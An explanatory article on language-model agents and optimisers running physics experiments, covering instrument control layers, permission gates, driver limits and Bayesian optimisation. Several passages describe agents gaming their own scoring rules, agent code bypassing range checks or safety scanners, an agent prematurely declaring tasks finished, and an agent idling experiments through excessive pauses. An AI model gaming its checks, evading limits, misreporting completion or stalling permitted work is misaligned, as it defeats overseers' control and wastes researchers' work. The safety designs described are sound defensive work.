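# Machine learning systems that set up and run physics experiments

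## What was reported, and what a self-running experiment consists of

A self-running experiment is one in which software sets the instruments, reads the results and chooses the next measurement, with no person acting in between. Physicists have used computers for parts of this work for at least a decade. Some laboratories now connect their instruments to language models, which are neural networks trained on text that can read and write both ordinary language and computer code. Such a model can take a goal in plain English, write a program to pursue it, and revise the program once the readings come back.

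In October 2026 the magazine New Scientist reported that physicists had adapted machine learning systems to set up and run laboratory experiments on their own. Взгляд's *Искусственный интеллект начал проводить опыты по физике* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of that report, names two physicists at Yale University. John Sous put the accuracy of current models at up to 94 percent on well-posed physics problems, while doubting that they could replace theorists in building new models. Logan Wright described an experiment in which a model controls the laser pulses that strike a rubidium atom. A fuller account of the Yale work appeared in a Pakistani newspaper, as The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*

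The 94 percent figure is for written questions, which test a different skill from running an apparatus. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 study in Nature Communications in which good answers to questions about a field did not reliably translate into competence in the laboratory. Wright's experiment therefore has to be examined separately.

### The Yale experiment

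Wright, who teaches a class on AI in physics research, told reporters that a language model "interacts with the world through language and code only". It cannot tighten a screw or notice that a cable has come loose. Wright's approach is to first make every input and output of the experiment machine-controlled, then give the model control of the machines. In many optics laboratories a student still turns some of the mirrors by hand or reads a value off a display, and a single step of that kind would halt the experiment until somebody came in. Much of the work therefore goes into building the experiment, before the model does anything.

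In one such experiment, the Yale team studies how laser pulses of different shapes affect a rubidium atom. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, controls the pulses and collects the data. A pulse's shape is how its strength changes over time. A pulse may switch on abruptly, hold steady and switch off. It may also swell and fade smoothly, or arrive as two bursts with a gap between them. More broadly, the shape also includes the light's phase, which is the timing of the wave's crests. An experimenter can shift the phase partway through the pulse.

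In textbook atomic physics, the shape of a light pulse can affect how likely it is to excite an atom, which is a reason to vary it. Rubidium has a single outer electron, and light of the right frequency lifts that electron from a lower energy level to a higher one. Let Ω(t) be how strongly the light drives the atom at time t. If the light matches the atom's frequency exactly and only two levels matter, the probability of finding the atom excited after a short pulse is sin²(θ/2), where θ = ∫Ω(t)dt is the area under the pulse. Pulses with the same area then have the same effect, whatever their shape. An area of π excites the atom with certainty, and an area of 2π returns it to where it started. The shape does matter when the light is off the atom's frequency by an amount Δ. For a weak pulse, the probability is then roughly ¼|∫Ω(t)e^(iΔt)dt|², which measures how much of the pulse's energy lies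 at the atom's frequency. Abrupt edges spread a pulse over a wider range of frequencies than smooth ones do, so a pulse with sharp edges can excite an atom that a smooth pulse of the same length would leave almost unexcited.

Real rubidium atoms have many energy levels, and strong pulses couple several of them at once, so simple formulas become unreliable and measurement becomes worthwhile. A pulse described by its strength at ten successive moments, with ten possible strengths at each, can have ten billion shapes. Measuring all of them at one per second would take over three centuries. A person or a system therefore has to choose which shapes to try, and a system that can keep choosing through the night is useful.

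How much the Yale system gains from this is hard to judge. According to The News International, one night can produce a week's worth of human work, and people can send in suggestions through a phone application. Взгляд reports that the experiments run around the clock without human participation, but the application lets people steer them, even though nobody has to stand at the bench. The claim about a week's work is believable, but it is about throughput. A forty-hour working week is a little over three times as long as a twelve-hour night, and a machine could plausibly make up most of that difference by taking no breaks and losing no time between measurements, without making better choices than a student would.

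Neither newspaper cites a paper on the rubidium experiment. The only published research behind their accounts is the preprint with the 94 percent figure, which concerns test questions. The description of the experiment, the comparison with a week's work and the phone application all come from what Wright told journalists. Both accounts leave out which property of the atom the team measures, how many shapes Claude has tried and how often a night's run fails. Other groups have published their methods in far more detail, and most of what follows about how such an experiment works comes from them.

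### From a goal to the next measurement

A language model by itself turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when people give it tools and run it in a loop of acting, reading the result and acting again. Reed, Daly and colleagues use the word in this sense in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), and say that an agent also needs access to files. The software around the model, called the harness, passes information to the model, runs its commands and keeps the records. Two popular harnesses are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Commands to an instrument go through a driver, a program that turns a command such as "set 0.5 volts" into signals that control the instrument.

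A simplified version of the rubidium experiment, with invented numbers, shows how these parts work together. Suppose the goal is to find the pulse shape that excites the atom most often without exceeding a certain peak power. A person writes the goal and the power limit into the harness. The model outputs a short program that requests a smooth pulse lasting 50 nanoseconds. The harness checks the request against the limit and runs the program. A driver converts the shape into a series of voltages for a modulator, which brightens and dims the laser beam. The pulse strikes the atom, a detector registers whether the atom gives off light, and another driver turns the detector's signal into a number.

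Each pulse shows only whether the atom was excited, so the program repeats it a thousand times. The harness returns the result to the model as text: the atom was excited in 62 percent of the trials, with a statistical uncertainty of about 1.5 percentage points. Suppose the model then tries a slightly longer pulse and gets 63 percent. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty, so a competent experimenter would repeat both measurements before calling the longer pulse better. An agent that skips this step will spend the night adjusting the pulse in response to random variation.

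An arrangement like this is a closed loop, in which each result determines the next measurement without a person in between. Many automated experiments are not closed loops. A script that tests five hundred preset pulse shapes overnight also runs unattended, but its last measurement would be the same regardless of the first result.

"AI runs the experiment" can describe a system in which a language model makes decisions during the measurement, or one in which the model only writes the control software beforehand. At the University of Oxford, researchers working on superconducting quantum processors divided the work among several agents. Some translate instructions, others evaluate data, and a central agent manages the execution, so the system can repeat an experiment or adapt it. In a project with QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, Claude wrote a program that returns a laser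 to its correct state after a disturbance. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*, the program is conventional, deterministic software. It now controls the laser on the test apparatus without the model's involvement.

Reed and colleagues report that agents running overnight often stop too early, and that their work degrades as the accumulated text grows and the original instructions lose influence. Their remedy is to put the loop inside an ordinary program that calls a fresh agent for each stretch of work, so that no single agent has to run for long. They also recommend preventing the agent from changing the rule that scores each result. Language models are known to exploit a measure of success instead of doing the task, and an agent that can edit its own scoring rule can easily raise its score. Actions that could do harm or that nobody can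 undo should pass through a gate, a point in the program where the agent must wait for a person's approval. People and the agent settle the goal and the boundaries before the run, so the agent can vary the settings within a safe range without asking each time.

### What "independently" can mean

An experimenter chooses settings, sets up the apparatus, and decides which measurements to make and what question they should answer. A system can do any one of these tasks while people do the rest, but reports of autonomous experiments rarely separate the tasks.

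Choosing settings is the oldest and best established of these tasks, and it does not require a language model. In 2016 physicists in Australia, among them Paul Wigley and Michael Hush, cooled a trapped gas to about one microkelvin, a millionth of a degree above absolute zero. They then gave a learning program control of three laser beams to cool the gas further, to nanokelvin temperatures. Wigley told Lab Manager that the program did things a person would not guess, such as moving one laser's power up and down while compensating with another. But it did so within narrow limits set by people, who had built the trap, done the first stage of cooling, picked the three beams and specified the goal. On the available description, the Yale experiment is mostly similar. Claude varies the pulses, while Wright's team provided the apparatus and the interest in pulse shapes.

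Setting up the apparatus is harder to automate because it requires handling physical objects. In optics, a mirror that is off by a fraction of a degree can make the beam miss the detector. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and fundamental physics, describes a platform in which a robot arm picks up the optical parts and puts them roughly in place, and a specialised tool then aligns them precisely. The platform's measurements varied less from one trial to the next than those of trained human operators doing the same tasks. Even when people have already put the parts in place, an agent may still have to get them working. An agent used by Reed and colleagues took a spectrometer that detects the magnetic signals of atomic nuclei from an uncalibrated state to a frequency precision of about one hertz.

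In such cases people design and build the equipment and decide what may be done to it. Reed and colleagues advise users to set clear boundaries on changes to an experiment, since agents often lack the context to tell a reasonable improvement from an unreasonable one. In the laser project, QuEra's engineers set the limits, supervised the work and defined success. Even when a program works out an entirely new arrangement of optical parts or detectors, people choose the question, decide what the device may be made of and set the standard for comparing designs, according to Techno-Science's *AI now designs unexpected physics experiments*.

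Choosing the measurements means deciding what evidence would settle a question and in what order to collect it. This takes more judgement than tuning a setting, because no single number measures how well the agent is doing. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that measures how electric current flows through quantum devices at very low temperatures. Experts spent a few hours developing a new experimental protocol, and the agent then worked autonomously. Its judgement depended heavily on a knowledge base that the team had designed for the task. The team tested several language models, and every one designed better measurements and reasoned more soundly with the knowledge base than without it. Gomez and colleagues also warn that the context people give a model steers its conclusions. The people who write an agent's background material can therefore influence the outcome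 even when the agent chooses all its measurements without help.

Choosing the question is the task people have automated least, and biology began automating it before physics did. In a 2004 paper in Nature, Ross King and colleagues described a robot scientist that formed hypotheses about the functions of genes and tested them. *OPERA* (2026), a study of language-model agents in optics, cites that paper among its forerunners. Laboratories that now add language models can give instructions and draw up plans more flexibly, but the older engineering requirements remain.

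In a recent system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, people and software shared the choice of what to test. The software helped produce 1,933 candidate hypotheses about yeast, involving 16 amino acids, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. The researchers then selected hypotheses involving five of those amino acids for testing. People also set the boundaries of the research and did some of the physical work.

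*End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (2026) makes the broadest claim in physics. It reports that a system of agents carried out entire studies on an optical bench. The agents had the bench's laser, power meter, light modulator and two cameras available from the start, and these instruments limit the questions that anyone can investigate with it.

Some evidence on how agents perform with less direction comes from AI research, where experiments are run in code and need no bench. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 agents that worked for twelve weeks on broad themes chosen by people, picking the specific hypotheses, designs and analyses themselves. Their papers scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour and clarity, but only 20 percent introduced a genuinely new method,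 concept or problem, compared with 89 percent of the human papers. Physics might turn out differently, since an instrument can return a result that nobody expected, and Wright predicts that AI will soon design an experiment that people cannot understand. For now, most journals and preprint servers accept only human authors, so, as Reed and colleagues note, a person must test an agent's finding, work out the range over which it holds and endorse it in public.

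## Connecting a language model to laboratory instruments

Each decision an agent makes has to reach the apparatus as a voltage, a motor step or a pulse of light. Several layers of software and electronics turn the model's text into these signals. Laboratories built most of these layers before language models existed, so that physicists could run instruments from a computer, and agents now use them too.

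### From a sentence to a voltage

The lowest layer is the instrument, which needs a port through which a computer can send it commands. *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez, 2025) describes a simple case with a Keithley 2450, which applies a voltage and measures the resulting current, and a motorised stage that moves a sample. The Keithley uses VISA, a widespread standard for communicating with instruments, so ordinary software libraries already support it. The stage uses a more specialised protocol, and the researchers had to give ChatGPT information from the manufacturer's documentation to get working code. They then built an agent that wrote a program for the Keithley, ran it, and revised it based on the output or error message until it had measured how the current through a light sensor changed with voltage.

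Writing separate code for each instrument is manageable with two instruments, but a laboratory with twenty needs a control framework, which provides a common way to address them all. QCoDeS, a framework for electronic measurements, represents an instrument as a set of named parameters, each with a unit and a range of allowed values. A physicist can write a program that sets a gate voltage without knowing which command a particular maker's voltage source uses, because the driver supplies it. ARTIQ does similar work for experiments on trapped ions and atoms, where timing matters more, and schedules laser and radio-frequency pulses with nanosecond precision.

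The tool interface is the layer above the framework. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for models to discover and call outside tools. A program called an MCP server lists the available tools, with a name, a description and the accepted inputs for each. The model outputs a request containing a tool's name and inputs. The harness sends this request to the server, which runs the matching code and returns the result as text. A laboratory can therefore switch models or harnesses without rewriting its instrument software.

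For a request to set a voltage and measure a current, the layers carry the following:

| Layer | On the way down | On the way back |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Text naming a tool and its inputs | The result, as text to read before the next step |
| Harness | The tool call, sent to the right server | The server's reply, with a record of the call |
| MCP server | Code or a command for the framework | A short summary of the data, or an error message |
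| Control framework | A parameter and a value within its range | A number with its unit, saved to a database |
| Driver | A command in the instrument's own format | The instrument's reply, converted to a number |
| Instrument | A voltage on a wire | A measured current |

A language model takes seconds to reply, but much of what happens in a physics experiment takes far less time. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent connected to a trapped-ion experiment at Duke University. The laser pulse that moved the calcium ion fully from one state to another lasted 4.97 microseconds. A reply that took two seconds would arrive about 400,000 pulse lengths late, and one that took a tenth of a second would still be about 20,000 late.

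The agent at Duke therefore writes the whole pulse sequence in advance, and dedicated electronics play it out. The MCP server runs on an ordinary computer and contains no real-time control logic. The agent submits an experiment, receives an identification number, checks the status until the run ends, then reads the results. Some experiments need constant correction, for example to hold a laser at one frequency. A circuit makes these corrections, and a model can occasionally adjust the circuit's settings. Xie and colleagues also consider language models unsuited to decisions that must be made in under a second, and suggest combining the models with real-time controllers and rule-based safety layers.

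### A notebook shared by physicist and agent

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes InstrMCP, an interface that physicists at MIT, the University of Washington and Boston College use to connect agents such as Claude Code to instruments that run under QCoDeS. It is built around a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines notes, runnable pieces of code called cells, and the code's output. The agent and the physicist work in the same notebook. The physicist can edit the code, watch the plots as data arrive and operate the instruments by hand. Both can add notes, so the notebook also serves as the laboratory's record of the experiment.

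The agent acts through tool calls. One tool lists the instruments and another reads their current values. Others add a cell to the notebook, run it, wait for a measurement to finish or fetch data from earlier runs. The tools give short answers unless the agent requests more detail, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. Some answers include advice. For example, when the agent starts a sweep, which is a measurement repeated while one setting moves through a range, the server's reply includes a suggestion to call the tool that waits for the sweep to end.

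InstrMCP has three levels of permission. In safe mode, the agent can read instruments, data and the notebook but change nothing. In unsafe mode, it can also edit and run notebook cells to change a setting or start a sweep, but the physicist must first approve each request in a dialog. Dangerous mode approves every request automatically. Cai and colleagues intend this mode for simulations and for experiments with a well-known safe range.

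In unsafe mode, one approval can cover many changes to an instrument. In one example from the paper, a single cell steps a magnet through 200 values between −9 and 9 tesla. The physicist approves running the cell and has to read the code to see what the magnet will do. A separate scanner checks each cell for suspicious patterns, such as an attempt to start another program. Cai and colleagues have not tested the scanner against deliberate evasion and say a determined user could get around it.

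### One request, from start to refusal

This example uses invented numbers but follows how InstrMCP works in unsafe mode. A physicist has a thin electronic device with a gate, an electrode whose voltage controls how many electrons the device holds. The physicist asks the agent to measure how the device's resistance changes as the gate voltage goes from −2 to 2 volts.

The agent first calls the tool that lists the instruments, which returns a voltage source for the gate and a meter for the resistance. A second call returns the details of the gate setting, including its present value of 0 volts and its allowed range of −3 to 3 volts. The laboratory put that range in a configuration file, called a station file, because a higher voltage might break through the insulating layer under the gate. The agent writes a cell that gradually lowers the gate to −2 volts and then steps it through 201 values,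 0.02 volts apart, waiting half a second at each.

The scanner finds nothing wrong with the cell, and the physicist reads and approves it. At every step, QCoDeS checks the value against the range, the driver sends the command and the source changes its output. After the wait, the meter's reading goes into the database. The sweep takes just under two minutes. The agent then loads the data, plots the resistance in the notebook and reports that it was still falling at 2 volts.

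To find where the fall ends, the agent writes a second cell that sets the gate to 5 volts. The physicist expects another routine request and approves it without noticing the voltage. QCoDeS checks the voltage against the allowed range and raises an error before the driver sends anything, so the gate stays at 2 volts. The agent receives the error message and can propose a sweep to 3 volts or ask the physicist whether the range could be wider.

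If the software checks each value only when its turn comes, a sweep from 2 to 5 volts will run up to 3 volts and stop, leaving the gate at 3 volts. The agent's code can also bypass the range check, because it runs in the same Python session as QCoDeS and can change the allowed range or send a raw command straight to the instrument. A physicist who reads the cell carefully could catch this, but in dangerous mode nobody reads it.

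The gate left at 3 volts shows why instruments are harder to hand over than software. A programmer can test code on a fresh copy and discard it after a failure, but an instrument keeps its state, so the next measurement starts where the last one stopped. Some samples also show hysteresis, meaning their response depends on whether the setting was rising or falling when it reached its present value. Readings drift too, for instance as the room warms up, so the same voltage can give a different resistance an hour later.

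Many instruments are also slow. The magnet example pauses for a hundredth of a second between steps, which suits the simulated magnet it was written for. A large superconducting magnet usually needs many minutes to go from −9 to 9 tesla, and a program that did not wait would record each reading against a field the magnet had not yet reached. Some mistakes are permanent, such as puncturing an insulating layer. Cai and colleagues built simulated instruments from recorded data because nobody can reset or copy live equipment for thousands of test runs. On these simulations, which leave out most drift and hysteresis, agents were far better at running measurements than at interpreting them.

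### Writing the limits into the driver

In InstrMCP, each laboratory sets up its own instruments and ranges. The Model Hardware Standard, which began as a collaboration between Anthropic and the Janelia Research Campus, is meant to make instrument descriptions uniform across devices. Janelia is a biomedical research centre run by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a consultancy's summary of reports by the first users, describes a microscope at Janelia that needed seven programs from different vendors, started in a fixed order. The researchers replaced them with one shared table of settings and readings that any program could use. This cut the time needed to add a camera from days to minutes.

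The standard specifies a driver with two basic kinds of command, "read" to get a quantity such as a temperature and "write" to set it. Anthropic says the driver also announces the device on the network in a standard format so an agent can find it. The device's owner can add plain-language notes about things the code does not show, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver turns these notes into a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent may adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Agents can then control the device through MCP, typed commands or code files. Code files suit long runs and operations too fast for a model to direct step by step.

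A model may overlook a plain-language note meant to protect the equipment, but a limit enforced in the driver should hold whatever the model writes. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor that caps the speed and angles of a heavy robot arm. MBF Bioscience, which makes the microscope software ScanImage, is testing a driver, not yet released to customers, that checks a complete configuration before a recording can start. The driver allows changes to only a few settings during the run, and its emergency stop goes directly to the hardware without waiting behind other commands.

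Research laboratories and manufacturers must apply for access, and Anthropic is admitting a first group. The standard is meant to work with any company's model, and Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the aim was to avoid locking scientists in to one vendor. Anthropic plans to make it open source after the preview, which began on 27 August 2026. As noze noted, neither the text of the specification nor any written security model was public two days later, so outsiders could not check how a driver enforces its limits. SiLA 2, a common standard for connecting laboratory instruments, has existed since 2018. Anthropic's standard differs by including a description of the device and its limits that a language model can read.

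The best evidence that the limits work comes from Carnegie Mellon University, again as reported by noze. Researchers there connected a pipetting machine, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras, and deliberately created six faults, including a missing plate, a rotated plate and a disconnected camera. The system blocked all six before any device moved. The test was small, though, and the people who built the system chose the faults. A laboratory will encounter others that nobody thought to test.

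### Checking code before it reaches trapped ions

Wang and colleagues put the safety check outside the program that the agent writes. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, wrote its own ARTIQ code from scratch, so nobody could approve a fixed list of commands beforehand. The agent had no direct connection to the apparatus. Every tool call went to a separate program, the safety filter, which forwarded the call only if it included a valid token. A token from the automatic check permitted one exact call and could be used only once, so the agent needed a new token if it changed even a single number in its code.

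The automatic filter first scans the code for forbidden constructs, such as commands that would start other programs. It then runs the code on a simulation of the control hardware, which produces a list of every operation the real devices would perform. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude and voltage on the list with the laboratory's limits for that device, and blocks the call if any value is outside them. If the laboratory has set no limits for a device, the filter also blocks the call, which then goes to a person for review.

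Some actions always need a person's token. One is switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions, because the trap would lose them all and the team would have to reload it. The agent also needed a person's token to use a waveform generator that the simulation does not cover, though one token can allow repeated use. The team kept the most hazardous equipment out of the agent's reach. The filter rejects any code that operates the valve for letting oxygen into the vacuum chamber, and the oven that supplies the atoms is not connected to the agent.

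The simulation cannot check every path through code whose next operation depends on a measurement. It always returns a count of zero photons, so it runs only the path for an ion that stays dark. A sequence with ten yes-or-no measurements has up to 1,024 paths, any of which could set a dangerous voltage. The filter is therefore designed to reject such code. This restriction matters little in routine calibration, where the agent can fix all the pulses before it reads any result, but it rules out experiments that must react to an ion within microseconds.

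The filter approved all 631 ordinary calibration programs in a test set, so its limits did not interfere with normal work. Some code that the team wrote to evade the filter got through, and they present it as protection against honest mistakes. The National Quantum Laboratory's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary for general readers, gives the impression that the system ran live ion experiments at both Duke and the University of Maryland. At Maryland, the system ran the real control hardware but had no signals from ions, so only the Duke work shows an agent measuring anything.

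### Approving each step or setting limits in advance

Requiring a person to approve every step is safest when that person is present and paying attention. If the agent in the gate-voltage example made a request every two minutes, it would make 360 in a twelve-hour night. A physicist who had approved the first fifty would probably read the rest less closely, and one who went home would find the experiment stopped at the second sweep. At QuEra, an agent that was improving the recovery of a laser often paused for confirmation before actions it rated as even slightly risky, and some experiments sat idle all night, noze reports. The team still preferred an agent that was too cautious to one that was not cautious enough.

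Preset limits work at any hour, but they cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. Several laser channels can each stay under their own limit while their combined light is too strong, unless the laboratory also limits the total. An agent can also do harm with permitted actions. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude got an error caused by bubbles in a protein solution and tried again in the same well with different settings, which created more bubbles. People had to explain the cause and tell it to move to a clean well.

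The Duke arrangement seems better than either extreme for an apparatus that people know well. Software checks the routine operations, a person approves the irreversible ones, and the most dangerous equipment stays disconnected. With a new sample, people may not yet know what voltage it can withstand, so approving each cell is worth the lost time, at least until the first measurements show where the limits should be.

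Neither method checks whether the experiment makes sense. When the Duke agent worked on cancelling magnetic noise from the power line, it repeatedly declared the task finished too early, and it kept adjusting two settings after they had stopped helping, though every one of those adjustments could be safe. The operator helped by looking at the results and suggesting a different approach, which is a better use of a physicist's time than approving hundreds of harmless voltages. Wang and colleagues have not yet left their system running unattended for a long period but plan to do so next.

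## Choosing the next setting by numerical optimisation

The agent at Duke chose its adjustments by reading results as text and writing another program. The older method uses a numerical optimiser, a program that sends settings to the instruments, receives a score for the result, and computes the next settings from the scores so far. People specify the settings, their ranges and the formula for the score. The optimiser then runs in a closed loop until it reaches a target or runs out of allotted measurements.

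A common version is Bayesian optimisation, in which the program keeps a statistical model that predicts the score for given settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces the method to work by Kushner in 1964 and Močkus in the 1970s. The method suits problems with up to about twenty settings, where measurements are slow or expensive enough to limit the total to a few hundred. The laser pulse in the rubidium example is described by its strength at ten successive moments, which is few enough settings for this method.

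### Predicting results that nobody has measured

The statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which rests on the assumption that similar settings give similar scores. A function called the kernel turns similarity into a number. For two settings x and x′, the squared-exponential kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

This equals 1 when the settings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length ℓ controls how fast it falls. A short length suits an experiment in which a small change in a setting can greatly change the result.

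Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, give the predicted mean μ and variance σ² of the score at a setting x:

μ(x) = **k**(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ **y**

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ **k**(x)

**y** is the list of scores measured so far, and **k**(x) lists the kernel values between x and each measured setting. K is the table of kernel values between every pair of measured settings, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of the measured scores. The variance is at most k(x, x), which is 1 for this kernel, and is smaller near settings that the program has measured. The second formula does not include the scores, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends only on which settings the program has measured and how noisy the readings are.

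The program then needs a rule for choosing. If it always picks the highest predicted mean, it can settle on a mediocre setting and never look elsewhere. If it always picks the greatest uncertainty, it spends measurements on regions that are clearly bad. Srinivas and colleagues analysed a rule that combines the two, choosing the setting with the largest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x)

where κ is a multiple that people select. They proved that if κ grows in a prescribed way, and the scores vary smoothly enough, the average shortfall from the best possible score shrinks towards zero.

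Take a dial with four positions, 0 to 3. The program has measured a score of 0 at setting 0 and a score of 1 at setting 2, without noise, and the kernel has length 1. The kernel value between the two measured settings is e⁻² ≈ 0.135. Setting 1 is one step from both, so each of its kernel values is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607. The formulas give a mean of 0.607 × (0 + 1) / 1.135 ≈ 0.53 and a variance of 1 − 2 × 0.607² / 1.135 ≈ 0.35, which is a standard deviation of 0.59. The same calculation for setting 3 uses kernel values of 0.011 and 0.607. With κ = 1, the four positions compare as follows:

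| Setting | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (measured) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 1.13 |
| 2 (measured) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1.41 |

The program tries setting 3. The predicted mean there is well below the score of 1 already measured, but only one measurement lies nearby, so the true score could be much higher. With κ below about 0.48, the program would stay at setting 2 and gain no new information. If setting 3 scores 0.4, the prediction for setting 1 becomes 0.60 ± 0.54. The sum, 1.14, is the highest of the four, so the program tries setting 1 next.

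### The condensate experiment of 2016

The Australian experiment of 2016 used a Gaussian process to make a Bose-Einstein condensate. A condensate forms when certain gases are cooled to within billionths of a degree of absolute zero, and many of their atoms settle into the same quantum state and behave as a single wave. Physicists first made one in a dilute gas in 1995, and the work won the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics.

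Wigley, Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Fast machine-learning online optimization of ultra-cold-atom experiments*, began with about 40 million rubidium atoms at roughly 5 microkelvin, held where two laser beams crossed. (The press account's three beams seem to be the three controls: the current of each laser, and a rotating plate that dims one of them further.) Lowering the power of the beams weakens the trap, so the most energetic atoms escape and the rest settle at a lower temperature. The difficulty is lowering the power so that the gas cools without most of it being lost.

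Five numbers described how each control changed over time: its starting value, its final value and three corrections to the straight line between them. The three controls and the total duration gave 16 settings. Trying every combination of ten values for each setting would take 10¹⁶ runs, or about 19 billion years at one run a minute. The program based the score on a photograph of the cloud taken 30 milliseconds after its release. A condensate has sharper edges than a warm cloud, and with only two runs per choice of settings, the researchers could measure the edges more reliably than the temperature.

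To pick the next settings, the program cycled from measuring where its model was least certain to measuring where the model predicted the best score. The researchers also let each setting move at most 20 percent of its range from its value in the best run so far, because larger jumps almost always lost every atom, and the program can't tell from an empty trap which direction is better.

The program reached a condensate after 30 runs, the first 20 of which were for training. The comparison method, Nelder-Mead, needed 145 runs. Nelder-Mead keeps a small group of trial points and repeatedly replaces the worst of them, without building a model that covers all the settings. The paper claims that the program needed ten times fewer runs, but this leaves out the training runs. With those included, it needed nearly five times fewer, based on a single optimisation with each method. Wigley told Lab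 Manager that the machine had learned to do the experiment in under an hour.

The ramps that surprised Wigley raised a control partway through, whereas the usual practice is to lower it steadily. Wigley and colleagues caution that the controls affect the trap in a complicated way, so the trap itself may still have become steadily shallower. The program worked without this information because it modelled the link between the controls and the final cloud directly, which spared the team a long study of what each control did to the trap.

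In a simpler version with seven settings, the researchers included one that was connected to nothing. The fitted model correctly showed that changing it made no difference. After they removed it, the program reached a condensate sooner and made a better one. The 16-setting version gave no such information, because its estimates of how much most of the settings mattered never settled. To save computing time, it used only the single best-fitting model, whereas the seven-setting version averaged over several.

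Six years later, a group at MIT used up to 55 settings. In *Machine-learning-accelerated Bose-Einstein condensation*, Vendeiro, Ramette and colleagues (2022) made a rubidium condensate in 575 milliseconds, which they believed was the fastest yet. They replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks, which are quicker to fit with so many settings, and a typical search tested about a thousand combinations over several hours. People still helped by dividing up the problem. The 575-millisecond sequence came from adding and tuning the cooling stages in turn, then readjusting 42 settings together. When the program tuned all 55 from scratch, the sequence took 650 milliseconds.

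### Steering light at Sandia

An optimiser can find good settings without showing why they work. A team at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tried to find the reason as well. They wanted to aim light produced by spontaneous emission, as in an LED, without bulky lenses. In spontaneous emission, the emitters act independently and the light spreads in many directions. The team's device was a semiconductor surface that contained light emitters and was covered with tiny resonators. A patterned laser beam makes the surface glow and also changes how each part of it bends light, so the pattern affects where the glow goes.

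Each pattern consisted of 3,840 numbers, far too many for a Gaussian process. *Self-driving lab discovers principles for steering spontaneous emission beyond conventional Fourier optics* (Desai, Addamane and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined two learning systems. The first was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its examples into a few numbers and rebuild them from those numbers. After training on 50,000 patterns, it could turn any four numbers into a complete pattern. The second system fitted a Gaussian process to those four numbers and chose the next pattern by expected improvement, a rule that estimates how far a new measurement is likely to beat the best so far. Each pattern's score was the share of the measured light that went towards the target angle.

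The search took about 300 experiments and five hours, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Physicists employ AI labmates to supercharge LED light control*. Over a range of 74 degrees, the new patterns sent on average 2.2 times as much of the light in the desired direction as the team's earlier sawtooth patterns. The largest improvement, at 14.4 degrees, was by a factor of 3.77, which the laboratory's announcement rounds to fourfold. Desai and colleagues note that with a limited number of experiments they found good patterns, but not necessarily the best possible ones.

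The explanation began with people looking at the winning patterns. They recognised a curve of the form y = ax² + bx. The first term is the profile of a lens, which focuses light, and the second is that of a grating, which deflects it. The team then varied a and b directly and measured the light again. A lens and a grating of the same sign steered it, while opposite signs did not. A third program searched for an equation linking a and b to the score. It began with a neural network built from operations such as squares, sines and products, and removed over 90 percent of the connections. For light leaving straight ahead, it arrived at

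D = 0.18(a − 0.033b)² + 0.029b² + 0.04 sin(3.52a − 0.04b) + 0.65

where D is the share of light in that direction. The equation summarises the measurements compactly, but it does not identify a physical cause. A diverging lens should spread the light further, yet it worked as well as a converging one when paired with the matching grating. Desai and colleagues suggest that light trapped beneath the surface may be escaping, and say that checking this needs more modelling.

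The 50,000 training patterns already included straight lines and parabolas, so the search probably found a good combination of shapes that people had supplied, although Sandia's announcement describes the result as an approach the team had never considered. The sweep of a and b is the strongest part of the work because it tested the researchers' interpretation separately from the program that had led them to it.

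### An agent that chose its own method

A language-model agent can also reduce a large number of settings to a few, using its knowledge of optics. Oguz, Christian and colleagues (*In Situ Training of Optical Neural Networks by Coding Agents*, 2026) gave such an agent an optical neural network, a device that does a neural network's calculations with light. Light bounces between a mirror and a screen whose pixels delay it by adjustable amounts, then reaches a camera. One area of the screen shows a handwritten 0, 1 or 2. Two others show patterns called masks, which together have several hundred thousand adjustable pixels. Each digit has its own region of the camera, and the region that receives the most light gives the device's answer.

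Masks designed in an idealised simulation classified 98 percent of test digits correctly there, but only 35 percent on the real device, about as good as guessing, because the simulation left out the device's imperfections. The team therefore had to train the network in place, adjusting the masks according to what the camera measured.

The agent was Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code. Through the harness, the agent could display any pattern and receive the camera image, but it had to state a hypothesis and an expected outcome with each request. It could record up to 51,200 images, which takes about an hour and a half, and its instructions forbade simulating the light.

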